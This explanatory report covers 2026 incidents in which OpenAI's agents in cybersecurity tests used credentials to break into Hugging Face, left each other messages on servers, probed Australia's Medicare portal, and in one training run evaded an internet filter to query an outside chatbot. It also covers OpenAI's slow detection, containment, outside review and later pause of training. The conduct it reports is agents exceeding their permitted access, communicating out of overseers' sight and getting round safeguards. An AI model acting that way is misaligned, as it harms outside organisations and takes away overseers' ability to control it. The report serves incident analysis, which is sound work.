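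On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. Willison writes that this reply was how OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible. According to his timeline, which is based on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI began revoking affected credentials on 19 July, a day before the first containment measures in its technical report.

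OpenAI contained the agents seven days after the intrusion ended and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. The monitoring tool worked, and responders correctly identified which test had caused the alert, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the test. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

The response on 5 July was much firmer but still incomplete. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and on 5 and 6 July it restricted the requests they could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave each other messages on the same kind of server. The new agents had been trained while the earlier message board existed, so deleting its messages and revoking credentials could not remove whatever they had learned from it.

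Responders had connected the message board to the cybersecurity test on 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. A stricter rule about stopping tests might have helped, as might a record linking the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response.

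Outside researchers have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The web version of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers events from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July. Both periods end before 19 July, so the account of how OpenAI discovered and contained the intrusion is mainly OpenAI's own.

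The technical report also claims that the guardrails in OpenAI's released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for.

The Medicare case took much longer. It involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and happened on 18 June. The laboratory learned of it in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. The laboratory knew for at least ten days before it told the government. During that time, the government couldn't use the laboratory's information to search its own logs or replace any exposed credentials.

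*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run evaded an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, it had disclosed the incident and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead connects the pause with incidents earlier in the summer.

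The delay was far shorter than in the other two cases, although OpenAI had spent August investigating its own agents and was presumably watching them more closely. The containment was also far broader. In June OpenAI had let a single test continue after an alert, but in September it stopped work on its best models across the company. A business that relied on one agent for its payroll or customer service would find a shutdown that broad much harder to accept.
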